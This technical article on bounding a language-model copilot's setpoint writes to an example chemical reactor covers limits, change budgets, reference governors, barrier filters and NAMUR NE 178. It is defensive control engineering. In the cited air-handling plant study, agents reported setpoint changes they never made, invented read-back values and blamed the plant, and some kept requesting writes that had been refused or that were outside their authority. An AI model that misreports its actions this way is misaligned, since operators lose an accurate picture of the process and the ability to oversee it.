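| Start sending again | The block stays in automatic until an operator hands over control |
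| Write to the limits, options, bypass and mode | The controller refuses every write |

If the clamp doesn't work, the reactor's target rises by only 2 °C, which is harmless. The engineer then restores the 160 °C limit and reads it back. A similar test with a temporary output limit shows whether the copilot can move the valve too far in manual or remote output mode. Interlocks are better tested on a simulator or with the reactor empty.

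Staff should repeat the tests after a full download or a change of instrument, because either could restore a default with the option off. Between tests, they can check ST_REV, a counter in Foundation Fieldbus blocks that Endress+Hauser describes as going up whenever someone changes one of a block's stored settings. Those settings include the setpoint limits and control options, but also the gain, so an increase doesn't prove that a limit has moved. After an increase, an engineer should compare the limits with the approved values before the copilot's next write.

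## Whether controller limits can bound every copilot write

If the example reactor's limits pass all of these tests, its engineers know that the clamps and rate limits work. They may want to conclude something stronger, that the copilot cannot endanger the reactor whatever it writes. The argument for that has five premises:

1. Every write passes through a limit.
2. The copilot cannot change the limits.
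3. The limits suit the plant's present state.
4. Values that are safe singly are safe in any combination and order.
5. Bounding the target bounds the process.

Conclusion: no copilot write can take the plant outside its operating envelope.

Engineers can make the first two premises true by design. The known gaps are modes that skip the limits, accounts that can change them, and downloads that replace the code containing them. A plant can close all three by allowing the copilot's account to write only setpoints, and only to the clamping module described earlier. The argument then covers only setpoint writes, because the copilot can make no others.

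The other three premises are about the process, so no permission can make them true.

### Limits that no longer suit the plant

A rough heat balance shows how a good limit can become a bad one. Each tonne per hour of feed releases 0.5 MW at 150 °C, and the figure doubles with every 10 °C:

heat release in MW = 0.5 × feed × 2^((temperature − 150) / 10)

The cooling jacket can remove at most 10 MW. This balance is separate from the simple linear model used for tuning, and it ignores that a reactor eventually runs short of unreacted feed. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, heat removal rises linearly as a reactor warms but heat production rises exponentially, and a runaway begins when production exceeds what the equipment can remove.

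At 12 tonnes per hour and 155 °C, the reactor releases 8.5 MW of heat, so a setpoint limit of 155 °C leaves some cooling in reserve. Deposits in the jacket and warmer cooling water in summer then reduce the heat the jacket can remove to at most 7 MW. At the same feed rate, the reactor can no longer hold any temperature above about 152 °C. The controller still accepts a setpoint of 155 °C because nobody has changed the limit, which would still pass every test.

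Whether a write is safe can depend as much on what happened an hour earlier as on the state of the equipment. ioMosaic (2021), a process safety consultancy, describes a batch reactor that staff cooled to 25 °C, which was too cold, before they resumed adding a reactant. The reaction was slow, which probably let unreacted material build up. By the end of the addition, the available cooling could not control the temperature, and the reactor exploded, though nobody was hurt. The same feed rate in a warmer batch might have caused no trouble.

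Some plants have several normal states. *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (2026) describes an air-handling plant in Korea with a drying wheel that operators can bypass. In bypass, a cooling coil alone holds the chamber's dew point near +5 °C, which leaves the air far damper than when the wheel is running. A humidity setpoint of 5% is routine with the wheel running but unattainable in bypass.

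The remedy is a limit that depends on the plant's state. The reactor's controller might accept copilot setpoints up to 155 °C while the jacket can remove at least 9.5 MW of heat, and up to 150 °C while it can remove at least 7 MW. It would accept none when the jacket can remove less than 7 MW or during start-up. Drug regulation has a precedent in the Q8 guideline, which, as published by the FDA, allows a design space to vary with time, for example over the temperature and pressure cycle of freeze-drying.

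State-dependent limits take more work to build and maintain. No instrument measures the jacket's maximum cooling directly, so the controller has to estimate it from flows and temperatures, and a faulty sensor could make it select the wide limit when the narrow one is needed. The controller should therefore use the narrowest limit whenever the estimate is missing or doubtful. Staff also have to repeat the tests for each state. When the limit drops below the present setpoint, the controller itself has to cool the reactor, preferably on a ramp. The method also covers only states that engineers thought of, so the controller would treat an unusually reactive delivery of feed as normal production.

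### Safe values in unsafe combinations

Engineers often study one variable at a time. They might raise the reactor's feed from its usual 8 tonnes per hour to 12 while holding the temperature at 150 °C, and raise the temperature to 160 °C while holding the feed at 8 tonnes per hour. If both trials succeed, they set the upper limits at 12 tonnes per hour and 160 °C.

| Feed | Temperature | Heat release | Cooling to spare |
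|---|---|---|---|
| 8 t/h | 150 °C | 4 MW | 6 MW |
| 12 t/h | 150 °C | 6 MW | 4 MW |
| 8 t/h | 160 °C | 8 MW | 2 MW |
| 12 t/h | 160 °C | 12 MW | None: 2 MW short |

A copilot that sets both values to their upper limits stays within each range but starts a runaway. At a feed rate of 12 tonnes per hour, full cooling cannot stop the temperature rising once the reactor is above about 157 °C. If each 2 MW of surplus heat warms the reactor by 1 °C a minute, the temperature takes 2.6 minutes to rise from 160 °C to the alarm limit at 165 °C, and less than 2 minutes more to reach the trip at 180 °C. The alarm's delay and the reactor's response time to a feed cut add up to 3 minutes, so the operator cannot prevent the trip. The trip shuts off the feed but cannot add cooling, because the coolant valve is already fully open.

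No equipment has failed in this example. Leveson, a safety engineer, argues that unplanned interactions among components can cause accidents even when every component works. For drug manufacturing, FDA's *Q8, Q9, and Q10 Questions and Answers (R5)* (2026) states that a set of proven acceptable ranges does not constitute a design space, because experiments on one variable at a time may miss interactions between variables.

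The simplest remedy is to narrow each range until the worst corner is safe. With the temperature limit at 155 °C, the worst combination releases 8.5 MW. But the plant then loses the option of running at 160 °C with less feed, which was safe. A combined limit keeps it:

highest setpoint = 150 + 10 × log₂( (cooling capacity − 2) / (0.5 × feed) ), and never above 160 °C

The 2 in the formula holds 2 MW in reserve. Because the cooling capacity is in the formula too, the same rule deals with the fouled jacket:

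| Feed | Highest setpoint with 10 MW of cooling | With 7 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 8 t/h | 160.0 °C | 153.2 °C |
| 10 t/h | 156.8 °C | 150.0 °C |
| 12 t/h | 154.2 °C | 147.4 °C |

The rule has to restrict the feed as well. Otherwise a copilot could set 160 °C at 8 tonnes per hour and then raise the feed to 12. The rule should also use the measured temperature whenever that is higher than the setpoint, because a reactor stays hot for a while after the setpoint drops.

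The order of writes matters for the same reason. To move from 12 tonnes per hour at 150 °C to 8 tonnes per hour at 160 °C, the copilot makes two writes. If it cuts the feed first, the heat release falls to 4 MW and then rises to 8 MW. If it raises the temperature first and the feed cut comes late, the heat release rises toward 12 MW, even though the starting and final conditions are both safe. With the combined limit, the controller rejects the write to 160 °C until the feed has fallen.

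A combined limit depends on accurate constants. If the heat release actually doubles every 8 °C, the reactor releases 9.5 MW at 160 °C and 8 tonnes per hour, which uses up three-quarters of the reserve. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of setpoints, and 20 setpoints make 190 pairs. The FDA expects companies to justify their choice of which interactions to study with a risk assessment, rather than to study them all. This is sensible, but some interactions may go unstudied.

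### Fifteen small writes

A limit on the size of each write does not limit the total change from a series of writes. With a limit of 2 °C per write and no absolute limit, a copilot can raise the reactor's setpoint from 150 °C to the trip temperature of 180 °C in 15 writes, each of which passes the check. An absolute limit of 160 °C stops the series after the fifth write.

An absolute limit still lets a copilot move the setpoint back and forth within the allowed range. Switching between 148 and 152 °C every ten minutes adds up to 24 °C of movement an hour. A cumulative change budget can cap that total at, say, 6 °C an hour. The controller adds up the sizes of the copilot's changes, regardless of direction, and rejects any write that would exceed the budget.

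Some budgets instead limit the net change from a starting value, so the choice of that value matters. If the reactor's copilot may move the setpoint 3 °C from wherever it was at midnight, it can reach 180 °C in ten days. The budget has to count from a baseline that only engineers can change.

Budgets can also block useful changes. A copilot that has used its 6 °C budget raising the setpoint cannot lower it when the reactor gets too warm. Moves back towards the baseline should therefore be exempt, and the operator's own changes should not count. A budget still allows slow drift and single bad changes that stay within it.

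### A live test on an air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep* (October 2026), Younghwan Joo and Sung-il Kim report testing limits like these on a working plant, the Korean air-handling plant with the drying wheel. Language-model agents changed the plant's setpoints. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band from −24 to −21 °C. In six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. Each run allowed changes to only one setpoint, and the researchers did not tell the agent which one.

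Every command went through a safety layer that made its checks in a fixed order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list for this run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change satisfy the plant's standing limits on automated changes, such as the maximum step and the cumulative limit?

Of the 61 commands that reached the layer, it refused 25:

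| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in that run | 15 |
| Cumulative change limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

The 15 refusals for the wrong setpoint were partly due to the test's design, because the agent could learn which setpoint it was allowed to change only by being refused. In 11 of them, it tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's documentation, should be adjusted together with the supply-air temperature. This was reasonable engineering but outside the agent's authority. The nine refusals under the cumulative limit are more informative. In one run, the agent kept requesting changes after using up its budget, and the test software stopped the run after five refusals in a row.

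The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded within 65 minutes. The permitted range of the supply-air setpoint would have allowed the chamber to warm by about 1 °C, but the budget, a cumulative limit of 3 °C on that setpoint, reduced this to about 0.5 °C. That was slightly below the 0.6 °C requested but still within the target band.

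The agents' reports were much less reliable than their commands. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had never made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while it reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it said it had read back. It twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and blamed the plant. Limits on writes cannot catch such false reports, because the controller receives no write to refuse. If the example reactor's operator asked for a lower temperature and got such a report, the reactor would stay hot while the operator believed it was cooling. The operator should trust the controller's record over the copilot's account, as Joo and Kim also recommend.

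The safety layer was software that checked each command before writing it to the plant's programmable logic controller. It ran outside the controller, on a machine the paper does not name. It had an advantage over instructions in a prompt because it did not depend on the language model's judgement, but it protected only the path through which the agent wrote. The plant's operators can also change setpoints from the supervisory software, and one of the real incidents that the researchers used elsewhere in the study was a sweep of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server.

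The runs on one plant showed that agents can achieve useful results while separate software refuses commands outside their authority. Every setpoint change during the runs went through that software. But 14 runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a failure in almost one run in five, and reading and testing the software's code would be better evidence of its reliability than more such runs. The check for recent human changes was not tested, because no person wrote to the plant during the runs. Combinations of setpoint changes were not tested either, because the agents could change only one setpoint at a time. A wrong setpoint is also far easier to recover from in a chamber that warms by less than 0.2 °C for each degree of setpoint, over several hours, than in a reactor that can run away in minutes.

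### From a bounded target to a bounded temperature

A setpoint limit bounds the temperature the controller aims for, but the envelope applies to the actual temperature in the vessel. The two can differ even when the copilot's request is reasonable. With the 20% overshoot assumed earlier, a jump from 150 to 160 °C takes the reactor to 162 °C. If the sensor reads 5 °C low, a setpoint of 158 °C holds the reactor at 163 °C, and everything that relies on that sensor, including the high alarm, is wrong by the same amount. If a valve sticks or a pump fails, the setpoint may no longer control the vessel temperature at all.

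The gap between the setpoint limit and the edge of the envelope covers only ordinary variation. To cover more than that, the control system has to predict how the process will respond to each new setpoint.

### Reference governors

A reference governor is added to an existing control loop and changes the setpoint (which control theorists call the reference) when necessary to keep the process within its constraints. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky survey the method in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (2016). The method suits a copilot well because the governor can treat the source of the setpoint as unknown. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021) describes the governor as a safety supervisor for setpoints from a human operator or a higher-level planner.

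At each step the governor has the requested setpoint r, the setpoint v that it applied last time, and the present state x of the process, which includes the temperature. It applies

new v = old v + κ × (r − old v)

where κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which the pair (new v, x) belongs to a safe set. A pair belongs to the safe set if the process, starting from x with v held constant from then on, is predicted to satisfy every constraint at every future moment. With κ = 1 the governor grants the whole request, and with κ = 0 it keeps the old setpoint.

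The guarantee follows by induction. If the last pair was in the safe set, holding the same setpoint keeps the process on a path that the governor has already found safe, so κ = 0 is always available. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions about disturbances and estimation errors, the constraints hold at all later times if the first pair is in the safe set.

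For the reactor with its 20% overshoot, the constraint is a peak of at most 160 °C. From a steady 150 °C, the copilot asks for 175 °C. A setpoint of v gives a peak of

v + 0.2 × (v − 150)

which reaches 160 °C when v is 158.3 °C. The governor therefore chooses κ = 1/3 and applies 158.3 °C. Once the reactor has settled there, the next step can be smaller and closer to the edge, at 159.7 °C. A fixed clamp at 158.3 °C would give the same result from 150 °C, but from 145 °C it would let the reactor peak at 161 °C, because the step is larger. The governor takes the starting point into account.

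A governor that handles feed and temperature together also deals with the problem of which to change first. On the way from 12 tonnes per hour at 150 °C to 8 tonnes per hour at 160 °C, it moves both targets in proportion, and the heat release at those targets never exceeds 8 MW. But the safe region is non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two safe points can pass outside it. The reactor releases 8 MW both at 12 tonnes per hour and 154.2 °C and at 8 tonnes per hour and 160 °C, but 8.2 MW halfway between them. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) notes that governors usually assume a convex region, and extends the method to regions made up of several convex pieces. For this reactor, engineers could draw a straight boundary slightly inside the curved one and give up a little of the safe region.

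The University of Colorado Boulder's *Reference Governors* describes governors as simple to interpret and says they need little computation. Most of the work is in building, testing and updating the model. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) lists typical assumptions: the loop beneath the governor is stable, the state is measured accurately, and the steady state for each setpoint is known. A copilot that could also change the controller's gain could make the loop unstable, which would invalidate the governor's predictions.

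The model can also become wrong while the governor is running. At 12 tonnes per hour and 154 °C, the reactor releases 7.9 MW. If its cooling capacity drops to 7 MW, the 154 °C setpoint is no longer safe. If the copilot has asked for 157 °C, every setpoint from 154 to 157 °C is also unsafe, and the classical governor cannot find a safe one because it searches only that interval. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) identifies this weakness for models that update during operation, and proposes a governor that can also choose setpoints outside the interval. A plant with a classical governor needs a separate rule that lowers the setpoint when cooling deteriorates.

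### Control barrier functions

A reference governor adjusts the setpoint, whereas a filter based on a control barrier function adjusts the command to the actuator. It therefore also limits the effect of a badly tuned controller. The barrier function h measures the distance to the edge of the safe region and is negative outside it. For the reactor's upper temperature limit:

h = 160 − temperature

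The filter requires that h shrink no faster than in proportion to its present size:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α at 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by at most 1 °C a minute at 150 °C, 0.2 °C a minute at 158 °C, and not at all at 160 °C. Because the permitted warming rate falls to zero at 160 °C, a reactor kept within the rule never heats past that limit.

At each moment the filter looks for the command closest to the one the controller wanted:

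minimise (command − controller's command)², subject to the condition on h

*Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) describes such a filter as changing the control law as little as necessary. At 158 °C and 8 tonnes per hour, the reactor releases 7.0 MW. If the PID calculation gives 5 MW of cooling, the reactor would warm by 1 °C a minute, so the filter raises the cooling to 6.6 MW, which slows the warming to 0.2 °C a minute. If the PID calculation gives 8 MW, the filter leaves it unchanged.

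At 158 °C and 12 tonnes per hour, the condition requires slightly more than the 10 MW of cooling available. No command satisfies it, and the reactor will leave its envelope. The filter needed to act earlier, so engineers have to choose a barrier that accounts for the maximum cooling, for example by lowering the 160 °C in the formula as the feed rises.

The basic condition also works only if the command acts directly on the rate of change of h. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows that without this direct effect, a filter cannot enforce the condition even with unlimited actuator power. The reactor's valve acts indirectly, by changing the coolant flow, which cools the jacket, which in turn cools the contents. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers extensions for such chains and for limited actuators. These extensions require a more detailed model, and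 the reactor's two-minute dead time needs further treatment.

Filters can also have side effects. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how a filtered system can settle in an undesired state, cycle indefinitely or drift without bound. In a milder case, a reactor might sit at 159 °C while the filter blocks the reduction in cooling that the PID controller calculates. The temperature would be within the envelope, but the loop would no longer be controlling to its setpoint. For most process loops, a governor is probably the easier choice, because it leaves the PID controller's output alone. A barrier filter makes more sense where a copilot can tune the loop or write the output.

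### NAMUR NE 178

Governors and barrier filters predict the process. NAMUR, an association of process companies that use automation technology, recommends a more administrative approach in NE 178, "Verification of Request", in which outside software requests changes but never writes to the controller itself. According to Valve World Expo, NE 178 divides the work between the plant's optimisation systems and its core process control, and the requester learns the outcome without seeing how the plant's automation works.

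Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, built all six steps. The reactor's copilot might send a request to "move to low feed and high temperature":

| Step | What it checks or does | In the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who is asking, and what may they request? | The copilot may request this change |
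| Request verification | Is the request complete and well formed? | It names a new operating point |
| Mapping | Which controller values does it affect? | The feed and temperature setpoints |
| Propagation | Holds the request in a queue | Waits behind more urgent requests |
| Acceptance | Is the plant ready? | Steady production, no warnings, an operator present |
| Mapping verification | Are the final values acceptable? | 8 t/h and 160 °C are within limits |

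The system stops any request that fails a step, and it never carries out only part of a request. The copilot cannot change a bypass setting or a rate limit through this route, because the mapping contains only changes that engineers defined in advance.

The acceptance step bases its decision on the plant's present state as well as on the request. Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, give the example of a water tank. An outside program asks to close the inlet valve, and the system refuses if the water level is already below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. They place that test in the final step, but it also makes the answer depend on the plant's state.

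NE 178 helps less with combinations. Zhao and colleagues' sample rules check each value against its own range, such as a motor speed of at most 2,000 revolutions per minute. Engineers would have to add the reactor's 8 MW rule themselves. The queue also releases requests by priority, so if the copilot sends a feed cut and then a temperature rise as separate requests and gives the rise a higher priority, the rise goes first. Both changes should go into one request, with the feed cut first in its list of writes and a rule that delays the rise until the feed has fallen. None of the six steps predicts overshoot, so a governor or a cautious limit still has to handle it.

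There is little evidence from practice. In a laboratory test, the system built by Zhao and colleagues accepted one valid request and rejected seven faulty ones, each designed to fail at a particular point. Plant operators triggered the requests by hand. Zhao and colleagues report that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178, and that the recommendation gives no specific guidance on how to carry out each step. The extra work falls mainly on the engineers who write and maintain a rule for every permitted change. A copilot is also less flexible, because it cannot request a change that nobody has defined.

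As in the Korean test, it matters where the checks run. Zhao and colleagues ran all six steps on one industrial computer, which then wrote the values to the plant's control server over a network cable. Like limits inside an AI product, these checks still need a clamp in the controller.

NE 178 deals with occasional requests. NAMUR has a separate recommendation, NE 194, for software that supplies setpoints continuously. It was written for conventional optimisers such as model predictive control, and it puts the interface in the control system, with configurable limits on values and their rate of change, a watchdog that detects when the outside program has stopped, and a defined fallback. A copilot that holds a setpoint for hours could use the same interface.

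### Harm inside the envelope

Even with all of these measures in place, the copilot can still do damage within the limits, because a write that is acceptable to run may still be a bad one. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a measured example in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*. A language-model agent wrote recipes for a machine that deposits layers about a nanometre thick. The machine's control application enforced the agent's permissions and the hardware interlocks, but it had no model of the deposition process. The machine accepted the recipe for the first scored mirror, but the mirror's layer spacing was 20% off target, against a tolerance of 3%. The calibration given to the agent did not match the machine's current behaviour. After two rounds of measurement and correction, the error fell to 0.79%.

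On the example reactor, a setpoint of 145 °C is within every limit in this section, and the reaction releases less heat than normal. The reaction is also about 30% slower, so the plant either makes less product or sends more unreacted feed downstream. The limits also allow 158 °C at low feed, but the reactor may then produce more impurities and wear out sooner. A copilot that chooses badly between these temperatures for a month could cost the plant more than a single trip.

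Narrower limits reduce such losses but also reduce what the copilot can contribute. If 150 °C is the only permitted setpoint, the copilot's choice of setpoint can neither harm nor improve the process. The plant therefore has to judge the copilot's choices by their results, using laboratory tests of the product, yield figures and inspections of the vessel. In the work by Penkov and colleagues, people entered every measurement used to score the mirrors, and the agent's account could not alter them. A plant should apply the same rules to the sample results that show whether 158 °C was a good setpoint.
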